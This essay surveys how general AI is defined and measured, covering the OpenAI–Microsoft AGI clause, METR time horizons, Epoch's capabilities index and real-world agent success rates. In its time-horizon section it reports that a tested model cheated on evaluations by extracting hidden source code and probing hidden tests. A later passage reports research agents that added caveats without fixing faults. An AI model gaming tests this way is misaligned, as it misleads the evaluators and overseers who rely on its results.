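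Their sharp distinction between capability and power is less convincing. Capability belongs to a system, while power is something they say people can choose to grant or withhold. But a system that is very good at finding security flaws might gain access that nobody meant to give it. Limits on such a system's power work only if it can't get around them.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) is more concerned with how researchers choose their goals. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including variety of tasks and variety of data, and warns that using the same word for all of them hides disagreement. It also describes a "generality debt", which builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Testers then can't check the tool under normal operating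 conditions, because nobody has specified what those conditions are.

Narayanan and Kapoor's most striking example is a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which OpenAI would count as having reached AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A narrow system could meet that standard if enough customers wanted the one thing it did. The agreement is also a counterexample to their claim that declaring AGI has no implications for business, since a contract can attach consequences to the declaration.

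Blili-Hamelin and colleagues show that vague goals and bad incentives accompany talk of AGI, but it is harder to show that the term makes them worse, since researchers also chase benchmark records in narrow fields such as image recognition. They concede that better definitions might ease some of the problems. But they argue that people usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want one unifying vision, whereas research needs many specific goals and a wider range of people choosing them. This objection applies equally to superhuman adaptable intelligence, which is also a single goal for the whole field and leaves others to decide what is useful.

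Even if these arguments are right, people can still compare the breadth of two systems once they have named the tasks. Sometimes the result doesn't depend on how much each task counts. In the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published, GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no weighting of those scores would put GPT-4 ahead.

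## The view that general AI is a matter of the work a system can do

Some researchers and companies define general AI by the jobs a system can do, regardless of which mental abilities it uses or how quickly it learned. They chose jobs because the definition needs a list of tasks, and employers have already divided paid work into jobs, set pay for each one and learned to tell good work from bad.

### Jobs as the standard

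In 2005, Nils Nilsson suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, he says a program passes by performing the jobs that people ordinarily perform, and he measures progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do. The examples on his lecture slides include both office jobs, such as financial examiner and computer programmer, and manual jobs, such as housekeeping cleaner. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) considers the employment test even more demanding than Ben Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree.

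The fraction of jobs that machines can do can rise without any machine becoming general. Machines now do most of the work that farm labourers did in 1900, but a combine harvester can do little besides harvest crops, and a thousand specialized programs could take over a thousand jobs in the same way. A test of generality must therefore require a single system to do the jobs. It also needs a list of jobs from a fixed date, because machines change which jobs exist.

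OpenAI's charter requires general AI to outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which raises similar problems. Suppose an AI outperformed people at all computer work but nothing else, and that this work took up 40% of working hours but earned 60% of wages. The AI would meet the definition if "most" refers to wages but not if it refers to hours. The value of the work also changes as machines improve. Once a machine can translate a contract for a few cents, people may spend less on translation, and the machine's skill at it would then count for less toward meeting the definition.

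The charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The principles Altman published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

People can also run the employment test on a small scale. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher picked tasks from his own work that needed long-term planning, creativity or taste. He spent 30 to 60 minutes per task trying to get AI systems to do it on their own, then considered whether he would use the result. This test is closer to real employment than an exam is, but its results depend on one person's standards and how well he instructs the systems.

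### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract

For several years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft tied a good deal of money to whether AGI had arrived. In 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, whose commercial rights would end once AGI existed. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that the charter's definition of AGI was too vague to determine when those rights would end. The $100 billion threshold that Narayanan and Kapoor criticize came from a 2023 agreement between the companies and was roughly the maximum profit OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to.

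In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including those developed after AGI.

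The trigger disappeared on 27 April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) take that phrase to mean that the clause is gone. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that when a reporter at the later Astra launch asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a spiritual concept.

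If OpenAI had formally declared AGI in March 2026, the declaration would have gone to the panel, with Microsoft's revenue share at stake. By September, OpenAI's president could welcome reporters to the "AGI era" without contractual consequences, and no outside body had to check his claim.

### Tests by concrete feat

Other tests cover a few easily pictured tasks instead of work across the whole economy. MIRI traces the coffee test to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who predicted in 2007 that no robot would ever be able to make coffee in a stranger's home. A robot would have to find the kitchen, work out how to use an unfamiliar coffee machine and search the cupboards for a cup. No robot appears to have passed in a documented trial by the end of 2026. Even a pass wouldn't settle whether the robot's AI was general, since engineers could build a robot that makes coffee in any kitchen but can't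 fold a shirt.

A longer list makes this kind of specialization harder. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published in December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet on ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Brundage loses, he would give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel of judges will decide. Developers may adapt a system to each task with modest resources, perhaps $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, but ten completely separate systems don't count. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

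In September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, and that he would like to see how Astra did (quoted in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*). He has a stake in the answer, and there don't seem to be any public trials under the bet's conditions. But the evidence is much stronger for some tasks than for others.

| Task | Human level required | Evidence at the end of 2026 |
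|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Ordinary adult | No known trial on the bet's terms |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | No known trial on the bet's terms |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | Ordinary adult | No known trial; in 2025, GPT-5 scored nothing for avoiding invented facts |
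| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Astra did this efficiently in ARC-AGI-3's simple grid games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Expert | No known trial on the bet's terms |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert | Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work |
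| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Among the best | No known success |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Among the best | No known success |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Among the best | OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof may be a candidate if it holds up |
| Convert proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check | Among the best | Astra helped formalize the Navier–Stokes proof; the bet suggests 20 successes on 20 papers |

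The coding and proof results come from the AGI Society's comparison. The closest evidence on long creative work concerns games. *Hurtling through 2026* describes its author's prediction that a model would turn a one-paragraph prompt into an original text adventure with ten hours of first-rate play, or an equally ambitious visual novel. Two AI models he consulted in mid-2026 agreed that this had clearly not happened yet.

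To reach eight tasks, Brundage needs a system to do at least two of the last four. Even if it can do the one on proofs, it must also produce a prize-calibre book, screenplay or discovery. Hardly anyone could do any of those, so a system could fail the test while being at least as general as most people. Success would be more informative than failure, and both men agree that it would be strong evidence of generality.

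Most of the tasks also require high reliability. A system that converted 95% of proofs correctly would have only a 36% chance of getting 20 out of 20 right. A pass-or-fail list therefore hides a lot of progress, and it doesn't show how reliability changes as the work gets longer.

### How the time horizon works

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a more gradual scale in 2023. He called a system a *t*-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given time *t*. A one-minute AGI could answer questions about a short passage, while a one-day AGI would also have to do things like develop a new app.

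METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, developed a related measure called the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines it as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon refers to human working time, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure for the version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026.

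1. METR assembles 228 tasks, mostly in software, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each has written instructions and an automatic scorer.
2. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in total. METR combines the successful times with a geometric mean, so successes after 2, 4 and 8 hours give 4 hours. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid timing and uses an expert's figure.
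3. The model attempts each task several times without help, and the same scorer marks every attempt.
4. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success *p* on a task that takes people time *t*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*.

Here *α* is higher for a more able model, and *β* is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. The horizon is the value of *t* at the chosen success rate. At 50%, the left side is zero, so log₂ *t* = *α*/*β*. At 80%, the left side is log 4, or about 1.39, so the horizon is shorter.

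For example, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original set of tasks. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) rounds the 50% horizon to 4 hours and 50 minutes. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, or 3.42 doublings longer, so *β* is 1.39/3.42, about 0.41. An eight-hour (480-minute) task is 0.73 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, so the log-odds of success are −0.41 × 0.73 = −0.30, and the chance of success is about 43%.

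The same curve gives Opus 4.5 a 91% chance of finishing a five-minute task and a 22% chance of finishing a 40-hour one. So the horizon isn't a strict limit on task length, since Opus 4.5 failed at some short tasks and would have finished some very long ones if the curve holds at that length.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a shorter account of the original study, suggests that agents struggle more with long sequences of actions than with the individual steps. But Opus 4.5 must also have failed some short tasks for reasons other than their length. If its risk of making a fatal mistake had been constant per minute of human work, its 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, over three times the measured one.

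The choice of success rate can also change how much progress a new model seems to make. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that on the original tasks, GPT-5 had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Opus 4.5 more than doubled the first figure but added only two minutes to the second. Part of that difference may be noise in the estimated slopes. Nguyen and Fithian found that a version of the curve with the same *β* for every model predicted results better on 11 of 12 measures. In that version, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both change by the same proportion from one model to the next.

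### The series and its ceiling

Most of the series below comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last value comes from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
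| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval: 5 to 66 hours) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | Roughly 16 hours, at the upper edge of the test's range |

The growth is large, but equal ratios in this table don't represent equal progress. When Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, they found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

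The latest values are also very uncertain. To locate a horizon, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. The top of its uncertainty interval is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. If horizons double every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress. Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 is clearly better than earlier models, but that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

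Cheating then made the measurement harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR says the resulting horizon depends heavily on how it detects and treats such attempts.

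Suppose, for example, that in 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks, a model succeeds honestly 40 times, fails 30 times and cheats 30 times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 57% if METR discards those attempts. The horizon is below 16 hours under the first rule and above 16 hours under the other two. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who wants honest work, but it may understate how often the model could have succeeded without cheating.

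METR has since widened its methods. In September, METR (2026) used five tasks to judge how much Claude Opus 5.5 might speed up AI research. The tasks included a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of conceptual argument. In November, METR released an updated time-horizon chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of the accompanying article, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

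### Does a longer horizon mean a more general system?

Ngo's definition requires success on *most cognitive tasks*, whereas METR applied the idea of a time scale mainly to software. A horizon therefore describes a model relative to a particular set of tasks, much as Majumdar's definition of AGI does. Yet Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, most of whom don't write software.

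Longer tasks arguably require a broader range of skills. A programmer can fix a bug in ten minutes by reading one file. A three-month project also involves finding out what the customer needs, choosing between designs, explaining delays and noticing when the original plan was a mistake. A system that could do all of this alone would have many of the skills of a manager or a researcher.

But METR's original tasks leave out much of what makes real projects broad. Lee points out that they are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while tasks at work often involve other people and changing goals. A 16-hour task in the test can therefore require a narrower range of abilities than two days of office work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam argues that time horizons on the AI companies' own research work are far shorter than METR's.

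The November update provides some direct evidence against treating a long software horizon as a sign of general ability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The result on evaluation design would be more informative if we knew what share of human-designed evaluations the same staff would reject.

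METR has also tried measuring work in money, which brings its measurements closer to OpenAI's definition. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person produce the same improvement for the same money. The person is better value than the AI only on budgets above it. METR tested this on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, and estimated that people spend about $2,500 of labour on each 1% gain.

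Six models started from a highly optimized record and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved on the record by about 1% and 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, which would buy 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour. The human cost figure is very uncertain, and none of the six models was as recent as Astra. Unlike a pass mark, though, this measure counts partial progress and shows when hiring a person would be cheaper.

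## Whether ability on tests carries over to other tasks and to real work

The models METR tested in November were improving quickly at coding but were still poor at designing evaluations. The main factual disagreement among the five views is how far ability at one task carries over to others. Chen and colleagues infer wide competence from good results in conversation and on expert problems, while critics such as Marcus think those results are weak evidence of anything outside the tests. Part of the evidence is statistics on whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others, and the rest comes from giving agents work that nobody designed as a test.

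### Do scores on different tests rise together?

Factor analysis, the method behind Hendrycks and colleagues' list of human abilities, also works on AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of psychological tests.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied this method to 156 language models and ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor explained 75% of the variance in scores. Each benchmark's loading, which is its correlation with the factor, was above 0.76, so the factor explained at least about 58% (0.76 squared) of the variance on each benchmark.

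*Benchmark correlations*, by the research organization Epoch AI, compares how 17 benchmarks rank the same AI models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Two benchmarks from different categories agree almost as well (0.68) as two from the same category (0.79).

Earlier studies were less consistent about the number of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another study from the same year found a single general factor. The blog attributes the difference partly to the choice of tests, since factor analysis needs a set that covers most aspects of the ability being studied. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, and machines may need a different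 one. The 2026 study has the same weakness, and by its own account, its high loadings are also a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI uses the agreement between benchmarks to combine 41 of them into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A simple average wouldn't work because few models have been tested on all of them, and because 80% on an easy benchmark shows less ability than 40% on a very hard one.

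*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the solution, which is to estimate the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together on one scale. If a model has capability *C* and a benchmark has difficulty *D*, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *α* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If *α* is 0.2, a model 5 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one 20 points above it should score 98%. A computer adjusts all the values of *C*, *D* and *α* until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Models from different years needn't take the same tests, provided that other models link them. For example, a 2025 model that took both an easy old test and a hard new one connects the models that took only one of the two.

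The formula doesn't fix the units. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged, and so would doubling all the distances and halving every *α*. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and measures everything else against those two. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the result to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Similarly, a model that gains ten ECI points a year has not necessarily gained equal amounts of ability each year, because the spacing depends on the curve Epoch chose.

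### A common factor without a common ability

A shared factor in test scores across models doesn't prove that each model has one general ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, even though no single trait produces both. Similarly, each generation of language models gets more computing power, more data and better training than the last, which could raise scores on many different tests at once.

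Suppose that coding and legal reasoning are completely separate skills, and that developers spend more on both with every release. If spending accounts for 70% of the variance in each score and the rest is independent, the two scores will have a correlation of 0.7, about what Epoch found. Yet a developer who improved only a model's coding would not improve its legal reasoning.

Some of the correlation certainly arises in this way. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* includes the caveat that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks that cover a long period. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), the study that found one general factor, also found that models with more parameters scored higher on it, with diminishing returns. The question in its subtitle is whether the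 factor indicates intelligence or achievement, the psychologists' term for knowledge and skill acquired through teaching. A student who has taken every course at a college will do well on all its exams, but the results won't show how she would do in a subject the college doesn't teach.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined the variation in benchmark scores that the common factor doesn't explain. It used principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sum of scores with the most variance, then the one with the next most variance that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component gave positive weight to all the benchmarks and captured about half the variance. Epoch filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain.

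The second component was barely distinguishable from noise, but it was easy to interpret. It gave positive weight to tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weight to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code, and this had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

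Epoch describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The early success of language models favours the first explanation, since training on ordinary web text let them beat specialized programs at many language tasks. Claudiness weakly favours the second, as does developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries, though they might spend this money even if skills transferred well.

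The difference matters most for tasks that no developer has thought worth paying for. Epoch suggests looking for an unusual benchmark that resembles nothing in the training data and checking whether scores on it follow the common factor. This is hard for outsiders because companies rarely disclose their training data.

### Adding people to the scale

The single scale works less well once it includes people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that humans score nearly perfectly on the ARC puzzles but close to chance on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions written for people with doctorates. Many models have shown the opposite pattern. A single difficulty rating for each benchmark cannot fit both groups if they differ on which test is harder. The post therefore extends the ECI to four axes of skill.

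Models differ from each other mainly in overall ability, but compared with people they are strong at some tasks and weak at others. A high ECI score is therefore good evidence that a model will beat an older model at a new task, but weaker evidence that it will beat a person who matched it on some other task.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) gives figures on how the company's own researchers use agents. OpenAI used an AI classifier to determine whether each task in the researchers' sessions with coding agents had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long they would take a person and excluded those with an unclear outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

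OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finish tasks without help. The first two rows of the table below are OpenAI's figures. The last two are rough estimates from fitting METR's curve to those two rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
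| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2¼ hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

If the curve is roughly right, the length of task that agents complete 50% of the time was doubling every five months, while the length they complete 80% of the time hardly changed. That would mean the agents were getting better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 80% figures are less certain than the 50% figures because they describe tasks far shorter than any in the data used to calculate them.

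Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two from the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
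| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories, from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure. The lowest rate is for a programming task, which is striking because programming is supposed to be what these models do best. Writing a function that passes a set of tests is evidently much easier than changing a large system that thousands of machines depend on.

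When Google released Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn, it published a similar chart of success by task length, covering a single period. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that some components of AI research are becoming automated but that people remain involved. Another iXBT article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), reports that AI writes more than 75% of the production code at Google DeepMind. Yet engineers fully delegated only 11.9% of code changes to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. Correct figures can therefore be used to argue either that AI does most of the programming there or that it does very little.

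### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam calculates in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, based on the two companies' data.

Naam compares these figures with estimates based on the ECI. Among the models that METR tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with each rise of about five ECI points, so forecasters can estimate a new model's horizon from its ECI score before METR has measured it. These estimates are about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the real figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times the real figure. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The rough figures in the table above are consistent with this.

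One reason for the gap is that METR's task lengths come from generally skilled programmers who are new to the task, while OpenAI's researchers work on code they know well. An expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster than METR's testers, so a job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might take them over two and a half hours. If the full factor of ten applied, the gap would shrink to about 3 times at OpenAI and 4 times at Google. With horizons doubling every four months, that amounts to seven or eight months of progress, compared with about 20 months without the correction. Naam is aware of this problem but thinks the discrepancies are too large for it to explain. That seems right, though the difference in familiarity could explain most of them.

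Real requests are also messier than test questions. A researcher may ask for something ambiguous or impossible, or the tools the agent relies on may break. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this. Even a few impossible requests make 80% success hard to reach. If one request in ten were impossible, an agent would have to complete 89% of the possible ones to complete 80% overall. Correcting the October rates on that assumption would lengthen the rough 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 26. That is an increase of about 60%, which is small compared with a factor of 33.

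Researchers' choice of tasks is harder to correct for. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Success rates rise even if the agents don't improve when researchers learn which jobs agents do well and delegate more of those. But if growing trust leads researchers to delegate harder jobs, the rates understate the improvement. The task lengths are also estimates, since nobody timed a person doing the same work. A consistent error in them would lengthen or shorten every horizon.

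An agent with a low 80% horizon can still be useful. Infobae also reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. A researcher who can check a result in five minutes will delegate a three-hour task even if the agent completes it only half the time. The 80% horizon matters much more when checking takes as long as the work or mistakes have serious consequences, though even 80% reliability would be too low for many jobs. Naam's comparison is therefore more relevant to whether AI can replace people at a job than to whether it helps them do it.

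### Freelance projects and an unpublished paper

OpenAI and Google measure their own products on their own work, almost all of which is technical. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs developed, covers a wider range of jobs. It consists of 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth an average of $600 each. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists architecture, animation, audio, graphic design and data analysis among the fields. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they consider the agent's work at least as good.

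When the benchmark came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of its freelance jobs, which *Remote Labor Index* describes as near the floor. Eight months later the rate was 16%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
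| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

The three newest models also had better supporting software than the earlier ones, which may explain part of the rise. All five agents predate Astra. Even so, the best of them failed to meet a client's standard on five out of six projects, though models were already winning gold medals at academic olympiads by then. The scoring gives no credit for partial success. An agent that designed an excellent building but delivered a file the client couldn't open would fail, and so would one that never understood the request.

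Research is an even harder case, because nobody can say in advance what a good answer will look like. Peter Kirgis and colleagues at Princeton and the UK's AI Security Institute describe a way to test it in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, then gave agents those questions, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the results in training or found them online. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed what the agents wrote.

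The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours reading the logs to find out why. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, could do the engineering and proposed some research directions that impressed the reviewers. But the agents dropped those directions after quick trials on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course after that. When their own automated reviews turned up serious faults, they added caveats to the paper without changing the research. They finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, though their instructions encouraged them to use it.

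This is a sample of two, and the reviewers knew a machine had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach. A blind comparison with papers by graduate students given the same six days would be more convincing, since many of those would probably get rejected too. The logs are better evidence than the verdicts, because an agent that ignores explicit limits on its paper's length has made a mistake regardless of the reviewers' biases.

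### Predictions from the five views

If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right that generality means handling tasks nobody planned for, agents should have some success at almost any kind of computer work. They do, even in the worst categories at OpenAI. Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that models match an individual human across almost all cognitive tasks. A score of 16% on freelance projects is weak evidence against that claim, because an individual human would also do badly. An animator who had to produce architectural drawings, a data analysis and a mixed audio track would fail most of the projects, and someone picked at random would probably fail nearly all of them. The agents' conduct in the research study is stronger evidence against the claim, because people with no scientific training can usually keep to a page limit and notice that they have money left.

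The researchers who divide intelligence into separate abilities expected weaknesses of this kind. An agent that loses track of its resources or sticks with a failing plan is weak in metacognition and executive functions, two of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties, and existing benchmarks hardly cover metacognition. Dividing intelligence this way explains how a model can do very well on the available tests and badly on a long project. Fourati's idea that one severe weakness holds back the whole system also fits, at least for open-ended research, but it fits less well for the training-run monitors, which succeed 79% of the time despite the same weaknesses.

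Chollet's warning that skill at familiar tasks is a poor guide to unfamiliar ones fits the gap that Naam found. But performance on unfamiliar tasks, the evidence he prefers, was not a much better predictor. In September, Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's new games with fewer actions than the human baseline, but in October OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Learning the rules of a small game in 20 minutes seems to differ from learning how a research group works, as ARC Prize suspected when it declined to call Astra AGI.

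Majumdar and Dhar and colleagues said that generality depends on the mix of tasks, and the company data support this. The same company's agents look dependable when monitoring a training run but hopeless when writing the code that serves a model. The strong correlations between benchmarks fit less well with Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that a system spread over many tasks should lose to specialists and may get worse at some of them. Models have mostly improved at everything together. However, growing budgets could be hiding the trade-offs, and Claudiness may be a small sign of one.

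Neither the ECI nor METR's horizons correctly predicted the level of success at OpenAI, at Google or on the freelance projects. This supports measuring the work directly, as people who define general AI by work would have advised. The benchmarks did indicate the right direction, though. As test scores rose in 2026, success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, and the best result on the freelance projects rose more than sixfold in eight months.

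## What the strongest systems can and cannot do at the end of 2026

Three American companies released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out on the 9th, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th and Google's Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). But the strongest system in a given field isn't always available to the public. OpenAI's mathematical results came from internal models that were unreleased when it announced the results. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, mainly to organizations it has verified.

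### Mathematics

OpenAI reports that the original GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check, as the AGI Society notes. Newer models have almost no room to score higher, so the better evidence now comes from problems that no mathematician had solved.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had only found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who runs the online list of these problems, had missed (The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). The ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026 were better supported. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims to resolve Erdős problems 146 and 180, among others, with proofs formalized in Lean,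 a programming language in which proofs are explicit enough for a computer to check every step.

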